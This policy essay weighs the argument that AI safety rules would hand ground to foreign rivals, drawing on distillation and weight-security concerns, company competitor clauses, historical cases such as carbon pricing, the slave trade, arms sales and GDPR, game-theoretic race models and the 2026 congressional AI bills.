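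The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Their token count doesn't show whether that is true. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of answers from other companies' models would be less than a thousandth of the total. But developers use such answers mostly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. At that point, a small amount of good material can change a model a lot.

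American developers also have an interest in the answer, because a rival's success is less embarrassing if the rival copied. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September. Three weeks later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which some Chinese commentators treat as proof that it can manage without distillation. The evidence supports the view that copying saved Chinese developers a good deal of time and money but doesn't explain everything they have done.

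tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, offer a useful way to divide the credit. They separate what Chinese developers get from their own compute, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, spying, employees returning from American companies, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the help American models give to Chinese researchers in their daily work. For a slowdown, the authors argue, the size of the current gap matters less than what would happen to it if American companies slowed down. They single out distillation because it probably matters a lot and American companies can do something about it.

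This creates a problem for a developer that blames Chinese progress on copying and also says China would overtake a slower America. The more its rivals depend on copying, the more they will slow down once they run out of things to copy. The developer can still say a pause would shrink its lead, but China could get ahead only through independent progress. Anthropic comes close to this problem. It thinks Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, smuggled or rented compute, and distillation, and that closing the last two routes could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that is right, Congress could make room for a fairly long safety delay by closing those two routes first.

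Anthropic does act on its argument, though. It has lobbied for tighter chip controls, and since September 2025 it has refused customers that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Refusing customers is stronger evidence of sincerity than the lobbying, because Anthropic sells no chips and the controls hurt its competitors. The refusals do also protect Anthropic's models from copying.

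Any closed developer can take similar steps, and a committee can ask how quickly it closes suspicious accounts and whether it makes resellers identify their customers. These checks reduce sales and annoy honest users. A company that refuses to make them for those reasons has a weak case for asking the public to accept more risk to protect the same lead.

### Theft of model weights

Theft would help a rival more than distillation, because a thief gets the whole model and can run it without paying to train it. The September advisory accuses Chinese companies of distillation, or copying what models do, but frontier developers have also had breaches. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The public learned of it only when The New York Times reported the breach in 2024.

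*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, is the standard study of how to protect models from theft. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five levels of security. The highest should withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states. RAND expected a developer to need years, and help from government, to reach that level, so a company can fall short of it without being careless. But opposing a security requirement on the ground that it would help China counts against a company, because the theft of a model could wipe out a lead of many months overnight.

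### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Frontier developers have also written the rivals argument into their own safety policies through competitor clauses, which let a company relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

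The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is looser. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and says Google's own adoption may depend on what others do.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to allow lower safeguards in much the same situation, but committed the company to admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version makes the idea part of the policy's structure. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will keep whatever others do from stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs, and promises to delay dangerous development only while Anthropic has a significant lead. Its short voluntary wait before using new models in research follows the same logic.

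Each clause is reasonable on its own, since a company that is alone in keeping an expensive safeguard may lose business and protect few people. The trouble starts when every company has one. Suppose safeguards are scored out of ten, and all the careful companies are at ten while a careless one is at three. A company with OpenAI's clause may go down to four. A company with Google's looser wording can then point to two competitors that have relaxed, one of them respected, and it has no minimum of its own. If it goes down to two, below the careless company, the company with OpenAI's clause may go down to three. If every careful company had adopted OpenAI's wording, none could have gone below four.

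OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each lapse raises the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose a careless company creates a 10% chance of disaster, and each of four others would add two percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. The first raises the risk by a fifth, from 10% to 12%. The fourth raises it by only an eighth, from 16% to 18%, so it can best claim that it made little difference, even though the four together have nearly doubled the risk.

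Companies know little about one another's internal safeguards, so a policy that lets them act on suspicion can be triggered when no rival has lapsed. That makes OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts valuable. When a company with a competitor clause makes the rivals argument, a legislator should ask which rival would trigger the clause. If it is an American company, a law requiring that company to keep the safeguard would remove the reason for the clause.

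### Whether the United States and China are racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks the AI race is mainly among American companies, and that the people who promote the story of a race with China benefit from it. In a Transformer article that draws on a paper he co-wrote, he calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

Some people and companies that promote the AI race have gained from it. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 on beating China to superintelligence. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages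 over $1.5 billion. These gains don't show that they are wrong, since a person who believed in the race for good reasons might well invest in it.

The evidence about China's aims is more useful. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing AGI. China's top economic planners have compared AI to steam engines and electricity. The government has not gathered the country's compute in one place, which any state project to build AGI the American way would need. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. According to Alexander, the Chinese strategy is to follow a year or two behind on models and win by using AI better in factories, robots and weapons.

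The best evidence on the other side is what China has built and paid for. Anthropic points out in its paper that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to reach the frontier. Its army is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. If Beijing knew about the distillation campaigns, as the security agencies say it probably did, that would suggest it at least tolerates an aggressive effort to catch up. Anthropic adds that "race" is misleading because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

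Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the day-to-day pressure on American developers comes mainly from each other. They are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models usually trail them by four to eight months, so an American company that delays a release usually loses customers to another American company first. His argument is weaker if he means that China can be ignored. A Chinese company that wants only to sell cheap, useful models will still catch up with an American company that stops improving its own, whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in superintelligence.

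China's aims matter more to the claim that second place would be a disaster. If Beijing mainly wants AI for factories and public services, a shorter American lead is a commercial problem and, because China's army also buys AI, a military one. It becomes an emergency only if one country can use its lead to shut the other out permanently. China's published plans contain little sign that its government is trying to do that, though they are weak evidence of what it would do if it thought it could. Talk of a race may also change China's aims. Washington's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. After it was published, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

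## What happened when other industries made the same argument

American frontier developers have never worked under a strict AI law, so nobody can check their forecast that one would only help their rivals. Other industries have made the same forecast about rules they faced, and governments sometimes imposed the rules anyway. Economists and historians have since studied what happened to carbon emissions, slave ships, weapons and online tracking.

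### Carbon pricing in Europe

Since 2005 the European Union's Emissions Trading System has required power stations and factories to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Makers of steel, cement and chemicals warned that the cost would push production, and its emissions, to countries without a carbon price. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. The hypothetical AI rule discussed earlier has a leakage rate of about 28% by this measure.

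Economists mostly predicted less carbon leakage than the industry did. Leakage is the share of emissions cuts offset by increases in countries without the policy. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies that modelled carbon prices in one group of countries. Most predicted leakage of 5% to 25% if governments took no measures at the border. The average was 14%, which would leave 86% of the cuts intact. Models of single industries such as cement sometimes predicted about 50%.

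The most detailed study of what followed, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024), used French government records from 1996 to 2012 to compare manufacturers in the EU's carbon trading system with similar ones outside it. The regulated firms emitted 14% less in the first phase and 16% less in the second. The study found no detectable fall in their output or employment, and no evidence that they had outsourced polluting work to unregulated firms or markets. Instead, they had bought equipment that used less energy. The method is weakest for the largest steel and cement plants, because nearly all of them were in the system, which left no similar unregulated plants to compare them with.

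Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated how much carbon went into making the goods that Europe traded. They tried four measures of how strict the trading system was for each sector and found no evidence that it had caused leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied companies that already operated both inside and outside Europe and so could move work most easily. They also found no sign that emissions had moved out of Europe.

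Free permits may explain part of this. The EU gave them to sectors with high carbon costs or a lot of foreign trade, and by the end of 2009 it was clear that 60% of sectors, with 95% of emissions, would qualify, according to CE Delft (2021), a Dutch consultancy. Suppose a cement works emits a million tonnes a year and a permit for one tonne costs €20. If it gets 90% of its permits free, it pays €2 million a year instead of €20 million, and it would lose free permits worth €18 million a year if it closed. The company still gains by cutting emissions, because it can sell unused permits, but it has a good reason not to move.

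The industries that predicted leakage were therefore paid to stay, whether or not they would have left. A surplus of permits also kept the price low for most of the period these studies cover. Since 2018 the price has risen several times over and the EU has handed out fewer free permits, so the results don't show what expensive permits would do.

Companies can comply with an AI testing rule by making the same product more safely, much as French manufacturers responded to the carbon price by making the same goods with less energy. But cement is heavy and a cement works takes years to build, while a business can switch to another company's AI model in an afternoon. The European evidence therefore supports cheap rules that leave companies a way to comply, but it is little help in judging expensive ones.

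### The British slave trade

On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the British slave trade. Some members said they agreed in principle but wanted to wait, because the French and the Dutch would not abolish theirs. The prime minister, William Pitt, answered them in a speech published in London that year as *The Speech of the Right Honourable William Pitt*.

Pitt thought that if the slave trade was even a thousandth part as criminal as the evidence suggested, Britain should give it up whatever other countries did. He said other countries had more right than Britain to ask why they should stop first, because Britain was the most deeply involved and had carried on after studying the evidence. He added that the trade would never end if every country waited for the others.

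He then predicted that France would not take over the British share, because its colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had bought three quarters of the slaves that French colonies required and was in revolt. He expected that the Portuguese, Dutch and Spanish would not want to rush further into the trade once Britain had renounced it, and that they would struggle to pay for it, since buying another 30,000 or 40,000 people would take £1.5 million to £2 million. If they took that money out of their other trades, British merchants could move into those.

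The House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually. In 1806 a member quoted in African Business' *Slavery* (2011) complained that Parliament had still taken no step, though even the man who wanted the longest delay had proposed ending the trade in 1800. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

SlaveVoyages, a database that historians have compiled from records of about 36,000 voyages, estimates how many captives each country's ships carried from Africa.

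| Ships of | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 749,000 | 284,000 | 0 |
| France | 433,000 | 136,000 | 68,000 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673,000 | 1,161,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Spain | 6,000 | 168,000 | 401,000 |
| United States, Netherlands and Denmark | 147,000 | 129,000 | 2,000 |
| All countries | 2,009,000 | 1,877,000 | 1,771,000 |

Pitt was right about France and the Dutch, the two rivals his opponents had named, but badly wrong about Portugal and Spain. Between the first period and the last, the countries that left or cut back carried 1.26 million fewer enslaved people, while Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships carried 1.02 million more. If all of that increase was replacement, it offset about 81% of the decline.

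That figure is rough. Cuban sugar and Brazilian coffee plantations were growing quickly, so Spanish and Brazilian traders would have bought more people even if Britain had stayed in the trade. But the British navy was by then seizing their ships, and without it they would have carried even more. Britain's withdrawal also seems to have helped them, because the price of captives on the African coast fell when the largest group of buyers left.

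By the formula used earlier, a ban that moves 81% of a trade to others does more harm than good if the replacements are more than about 1.2 times as harmful as the trade they replace. Illegal traders had strong reasons to crowd their ships and sail fast, so the ban alone may have prevented little suffering at first.

After the ban, Britain paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 in connection with treaties restricting the trade. Its warships off West Africa seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. In 1850 the navy entered Brazilian harbours to attack slave ships. Brazil then enforced its own ban, and its slave trade collapsed within a few years. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, counting economic losses as well as naval spending,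 and that about 5,000 Britons died in it.

The people who said others would take over the slave trade were therefore mostly right about the next forty years. But Pitt was right in the long run that other countries' conduct depended partly on Britain's, since a Britain that still traded in slaves could hardly have demanded that Brazil stop. Similarly, an American government that wants China to limit dangerous AI research will find it hard to ask for limits it refuses to accept itself.

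The comparison has limits. Each slave voyage was a terrible crime, so Britain had a duty to end its own trade even if other countries continued theirs. Most AI development is not wrong in itself, so a developer can't usually answer the rivals argument by saying that its work would be wrong anyway. Britain could also use by far the world's strongest navy to make other countries stop. The United States has no comparable way to make Chinese laboratories stop, though its control over advanced chips gives it some power over how fast they progress.

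### Arms sales

"If we don't sell it, someone else will" is a common slogan in the arms trade. The Trump administration used it in 2019 to argue against suspending sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as Yousif recalls in *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth*.

Governments rarely test this argument. *Business as Usual* (2026), a report on how the main arms exporters behave in wartime, finds no clear case of a major exporter halting arms sales when a war broke out. The exporters that held back mostly did so with small, poor countries that bought few weapons anyway, or with countries they were already hostile to. Most evidence about what buyers do after losing a supplier therefore comes from partial and temporary embargoes.

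Some cases support the argument. Rounds (2019), in *The Case Against Arms Embargos, Even for Saudi Arabia*, points to Egypt, which had bought only American fighter jets for more than thirty years. The United States suspended deliveries after Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013. Two years later Egypt agreed to buy nearly 50 Russian fighters and more than two dozen French ones. Indonesia, under an American embargo from 1999, ordered Russian fighters in 2003 and kept buying them after the embargo ended. Rounds, an American fighter pilot then writing a doctorate on the subject, concludes that buyers would rather find new suppliers than change their behaviour.

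Miller and Binder (2019) reply in *The Case for Arms Embargoes Against Uncooperative Partners* that Egypt and the Emirates had long wanted more suppliers. If so, the United States would have lost some of those sales even without the embargo. They add that American officials had told Egypt the suspension would soon end.

Turkey shows how hard it can be to leave Western arms suppliers. According to the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), when Turkey could not buy from the United States, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members. It lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air defence system, which it then left switched off for fear of further sanctions and of losing access to Western aircraft. It also pressed Washington for more F-16s, because its maintenance and supply systems are built around that aircraft. Over the longer term,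 though, Turkey turned to making its own weapons, and the share of its equipment bought abroad fell from 70% to 30% in the decades after the American embargo of 1975–1978.

Researchers have not established how often arms buyers switch suppliers. Richard Johnson's *Decision-Making in the Arms of a Dependent Relationship* (2020) comes closest, with a statistical analysis of changes in the suppliers of major weapons between 1955 and 2007. He argues that heavily dependent buyers need not look for other suppliers, because an exporter that bullies one customer frightens the others. He found that the effect of dependence varies with the type of exporter and weapon. Mehrl, a political scientist at Leeds, expected new leaders to order fewer arms from their predecessors' suppliers but found no support for this. Both results suggest that buyers don't change suppliers readily.

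The type of weapon makes a large difference. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counts 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, compared with three before then. It reports that 11 of the 18 bought from China, while the United States, which restricted its exports, sold to only one country. The American restrictions probably delayed some of these countries but did not stop them from getting armed drones. Some of the 11 might have bought from China even if American drones had been on sale, because the Chinese ones were cheaper.

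Fighter jets are different, because the market for advanced weapons has become less competitive as it has grown. In *Biden's Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (Erickson, Caverley and colleagues, 2023), Jonathan Caverley attributes this to barriers to entry, economies of scale and network effects that all favour the United States. Defense News' *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports* (2026) reports that Russia, the rival usually expected to make the sale if the United States doesn't, made only 6.8% of the world's arms transfers in 2021–2025, about a third of its share in the previous five years.

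The supplier that replaces an American company is also often from a friendly country. RAND's *Understanding Partner Preferences in the Selection of Defense Capabilities* describes Poland's purchase of light attack aircraft from South Korea and the Philippines' purchase of radar from Japan, and treats both as acceptable or even useful to the United States. Similarly, an American company that loses a customer because of an AI law may lose it to a British or French developer.

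Frontier AI has something in common with both kinds of weapon. A company that uses a model to draft emails can replace it as easily as a government can buy a Chinese drone. A bank that has spent two years building a model into its systems, training staff and passing security reviews would find it harder to switch, like Turkey with its F-16s. A law aimed at the most capable AI models would affect many customers like the bank, but standard ways of connecting software to AI models are making it easier for them to switch.

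### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Critics had warned, partly correctly, that it would strengthen Google and Facebook against smaller firms that couldn't afford the lawyers.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, counting visitors and similar jobs. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the market's relative concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Both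 changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) found a similar pattern on about 110,000 websites. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively little and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Smaller firms also suffered in the market for phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

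Google's share can rise even if it takes over none of the lost business. Suppose websites have 100 connections to vendors, 40 of them to Google. After a privacy law they have 85, 38 of them to Google. Google's share has risen from 40% to about 45%, but it has two fewer connections, so the substitution share is zero. Peukert's result looks similar. The websites mostly dropped trackers without replacing them, which was part of the law's purpose.

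The law still hurt competition. A company with a larger share can charge more, and some of the vanished apps would have been useful. The case is good evidence for the worry that an AI law with heavy fixed costs would favour OpenAI and Google over start-ups. It is much weaker evidence that AI rules help careless foreign rivals, since the winners were large companies that had to obey the same law. Jian Jia and colleagues (2021) did find that investors made fewer deals with EU technology firms, relative to American ones, after the law took effect. That is closer to the fear about China, though a fall in investment doesn't mean that customers moved to foreign firms.

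### When rivals take over most of the activity

Rivals took over most of the activity when they could expand quickly, buyers could switch easily, and the rule stopped regulated companies from supplying something buyers still wanted. The table treats fighters and drones separately because their markets worked differently.

| Case | Could rivals expand quickly? | Could buyers switch easily? | Did the rule stop the supply? | Did rivals take over? |
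|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing | Partly | Partly | No | No sign of it while permits were cheap |
| British slave trade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, for about forty years |
| Fighter jets | A few could | No | For some buyers, for a time | Sometimes, after several years |
| Armed drones | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Largely |
| Data protection | Yes | Yes | No | Large firms gained share, but little business moved to them |

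It also matters whether a rule covers rivals. The GDPR applied to Google as well as to its small competitors, but Britain's ban on the slave trade did not apply to Portuguese ships until Britain extended it by treaty and by force.

In frontier AI, some rivals can expand more easily than others. American competitors can buy more chips and serve more customers within months. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they could not easily serve a large part of the world from their own data centres. But many of their best models are open-weight, and an American cloud company with plenty of chips can run one for its customers. The Chinese chip shortage therefore protects regulated developers much less than it otherwise would.

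Customers can easily switch from American to Chinese models for routine work, where the best Chinese models are nearly as good. Switching is harder for the most difficult tasks, where Chinese models trail by several months, and for customers who won't trust a Chinese model with their data. Demand is growing so fast that many buyers would look for another model if an American one were slightly slower or more expensive.

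Disclosure and testing rules let a developer keep selling its models, as the carbon price let French factories keep making goods. Europe is therefore the closer comparison for these rules, and the substitution share should be low unless compliance becomes very expensive. A ban on releasing models above a certain ability would be more like the drone restrictions, and most of the business would probably move to whoever could still supply such models. The ban would have to prevent a great deal of harm to justify that shift.

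A long American moratorium on AI development would shrink the country's lead even if no customers switched to Chinese developers, because Chinese laboratories don't need American customers to continue their research. None of the four cases lets us measure this effect. The closest parallel is the fall in slave prices on the African coast after 1807, when one group of buyers withdrew and the trade became cheaper for the rest. If American developers paused and bought fewer chips, Nvidia would look for other customers, and Chinese developers would be among the keenest. How much they gained would depend on whether the United States kept its export controls in place during the pause.

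## Choosing a rule that answers the argument

When the argument is partly true of a bill, a legislator can often amend the bill to remove the advantage it would give rivals. The right change depends on why the developers are racing. Some companies would be careful if they trusted their rivals to be careful too, while others would cut corners even then.

### Two kinds of race

Askell and colleagues worked out this difference in 2019, when hardly any law dealt with AI specifically. In their analysis, each of two developers either builds its models responsibly or cuts corners to go faster, and its payoff depends on what the other one does. They used letters for the payoffs, but the tables below use invented numbers, with developer A's payoff first.

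Suppose each developer prefers to be careful if the other one is.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by being careful if it expects B to be careful (4 against 3), and by racing if it expects B to race (2 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The two companies can get stuck racing, although both would prefer not to, because neither trusts the other to be careful.

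The table also shows how much trust they need. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Being careful is better for A if p is above two thirds.

Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays A better whatever B does, so trust doesn't help.

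In both games the companies would rather both be careful than both race, so an executive in either can sincerely ask for a law that binds everyone. But the two games need different laws. In the stag hunt, disclosure and outside inspectors may be enough, because each company mainly needs evidence that the other is being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would still have a reason to break the law it had asked for, so the law needs penalties. A fine worth 1.5 on any company that races would turn the second table into a stag hunt in which A needs to be only 50% sure that B will be careful. With a fine above 2, being careful is best for A whatever B does.

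In 2019, Askell and colleagues did not know whether AI companies would have this problem, but several of the companies' leaders now say that they do. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Companies in a stag hunt would do this, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would too, because voicing support doesn't commit them to slowing down.

Two other changes make voluntary promises less reliable. The leading American developers are now close together, and Askell and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in that case because a company gains more by cutting corners. Since their paper, AI has also begun to speed up its own development, and they noted that very fast progress makes a race more like a game played once, with no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

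Self-regulation, which Johnson suggests for the companies, has a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear plant operators inspect one another. Most researchers consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

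### Five ways to write the rule

A law can apply to every company that sells in a market, wherever it is based, as SB 1047 would have done in California. Within that market, the premise about less careful rivals then mostly fails. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. They worried that AI companies could move abroad to escape national rules, but this kind of law still applies to a company that moves if it keeps selling in the market.

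This design doesn't slow research in Chinese laboratories or stop Americans from downloading open-weight models, though a law can cover the American cloud companies that run those models for customers.

**Size thresholds** address the premise that the rule slows developers by exempting small ones, for whom compliance is a heavy burden. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, set duties that grew with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But an exempt company could become the careless rival. Suppose a law covered only models trained with at least a tenth of GPT-5's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth, so it would have been exempt although it scored only five points lower on Epoch's index. Revenue thresholds have a similar gap,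 since a well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. A better threshold would also cover any model that matches the covered ones on tests of dangerous abilities, regardless of the compute used to train it.

**Obligations that start when rivals accept them** mean that no developer has to go first. The obvious risk is that the obligations never start. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some of them never have. A safer version puts a light rule into force at once and makes only the stricter part conditional. Congress could require a 14-day wait before a developer uses a stronger model in its research, and lengthen the wait to 90 days if China adopts one too.

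**Export controls joined to a safety rule** slow the rival while the rule slows the developer. Suppose a rule means that American developers make only nine months' progress in a year. If China makes a full year's progress, an eight-month lead shrinks to five. If tighter controls slow China by a quarter, the lead stays at eight. In the stag hunt, such controls would raise A's payoff from being careful alone. If that payoff rose from 0 to 1, A would need to be 50% sure that B will be careful, instead of 67%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change would make no difference.

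Chip controls only partly hold back Chinese developers, who make up for some of the compute they lack. A later administration could also loosen the controls and leave the safety rule in place. If Congress puts both in one law, it can make the rule's expensive duties lapse when the controls do.

**A verified treaty** deals with foreign rivals most directly, because they would have to take the same precautions. The usual objection is that China would cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the other side then races too, so the cheat gets 2 instead of 5. Cheating yields 5 − 3q on average, which is less than the 4 from complying if q is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss half the cheating and still deter it. But if racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, they would have to catch nearly 90% of it. People who think AI is a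 winner-takes-all race are right to demand much stricter inspection, though they also have the most to gain from a treaty that works.

So far the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which has no inspectors at all.

### A weak rule on the wrong companies

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that weak rules on the companies that use AI models, such as hospitals, banks and software companies, can make products less safe. Some opponents of rules on frontier developers would rather regulate these companies, which seems to avoid the argument about rivals because it leaves the developers free to race.

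In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose model and chooses how much safety to put into it. A specialist company then adapts the model for a particular use and can add more safety. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on how safe the finished product is. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

The numbers below are a worked example of that simplest version. Each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and its cost is the square of the number of units it adds itself.

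| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.8, specialist responsible | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, each company adds half a unit of safety, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than it earns. When the law makes the specialist responsible for reaching 0.8, the developer knows that the product will reach 0.8 whatever it does, so it stops spending on safety and its profit rises. The specialist does all the safety work, still makes a small profit, and has no reason to go beyond the minimum. The product ends up less safe than with no rule.

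Stricter minimum safety standards for both companies make the product safer and both companies richer. Each wants the other to add more safety, and the law lets each rely on the other to do so.

Laufer and colleagues also simulate one developer with three specialists. When a safety minimum applies only to the specialists, products become less safe in two of the three fields, and total safety falls. The effect appears across a wide range of settings, provided that the developer was spending something on safety before the rule and the specialist can still make a profit. The model assumes that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety, which is often not true of AI.

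The condition about prior spending matters for open-weight models. If a Chinese company publishes a model without spending anything on safeguards, a rule on the American companies that use it can't make the Chinese company spend less. So Congress can regulate companies that adapt or host such models with little risk of reducing spending on safeguards. The risk is greater if Congress puts duties on OpenAI's or Google's customers but exempts OpenAI and Google.

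### The proposals of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run tests and could let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. Its table also covers Amodei's November plan and "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that employees of frontier developers signed in July.

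| Proposal | What it would do | Does it bind American rivals? | Does it bind Chinese rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if they are large enough | At most, for models released in the United States |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes | At most, for models released in the United States |
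| SAFE AI Act, draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators work inside companies, models must meet federal standards, and an agency may limit the growth of capabilities | Yes | At most, for models released in the United States |
| Amodei's November plan | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a wait before using stronger models in research, and a slower pace | Yes | No, but it adds talks with China and export controls |
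| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Asks Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development | No, it is only a request | Only if the effort leads to an agreement |

All three bills answer the worry about competitors at home. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only a law could require independent monitors "of all companies". Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei also wants his rules to apply to every frontier company, and that people outside Anthropic have responded coolly to his rules.

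Each bill's definitions of a developer and a release determine how far it covers a Chinese company that sells in the United States, so a legislator should read those definitions first. No American statute can put evaluators in a Beijing laboratory. This matters little for the MONITOR Act, which mainly controls what companies may release to American customers, but it matters a lot for the SAFE AI Act, whose limits on the growth of capabilities would slow American research directly. The rivals argument is stronger against those limits than against anything else in the three bills.

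The draft could still answer the argument, because it lets the agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set limits that aren't fixed in the law. The agency could start with loose limits and tighten them when China accepts similar ones. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 11 times larger after those 18 months. But the delay also gives time to negotiate, and Congress could make the growth limits depend on the result.

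Amodei's plan answers the concern about China most completely, because it deals with Chinese research as well as American. It is also the least binding, since Amodei describes it as an early outline for legislation. The employees' statement has the right scope but no legal force.

The three bills could still lead to stricter rules in some states than in others. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A company worried about conflicting state laws can fairly object to this, but the objection is about paperwork rather than losing ground to rivals, who must follow the same law in any state where they sell.

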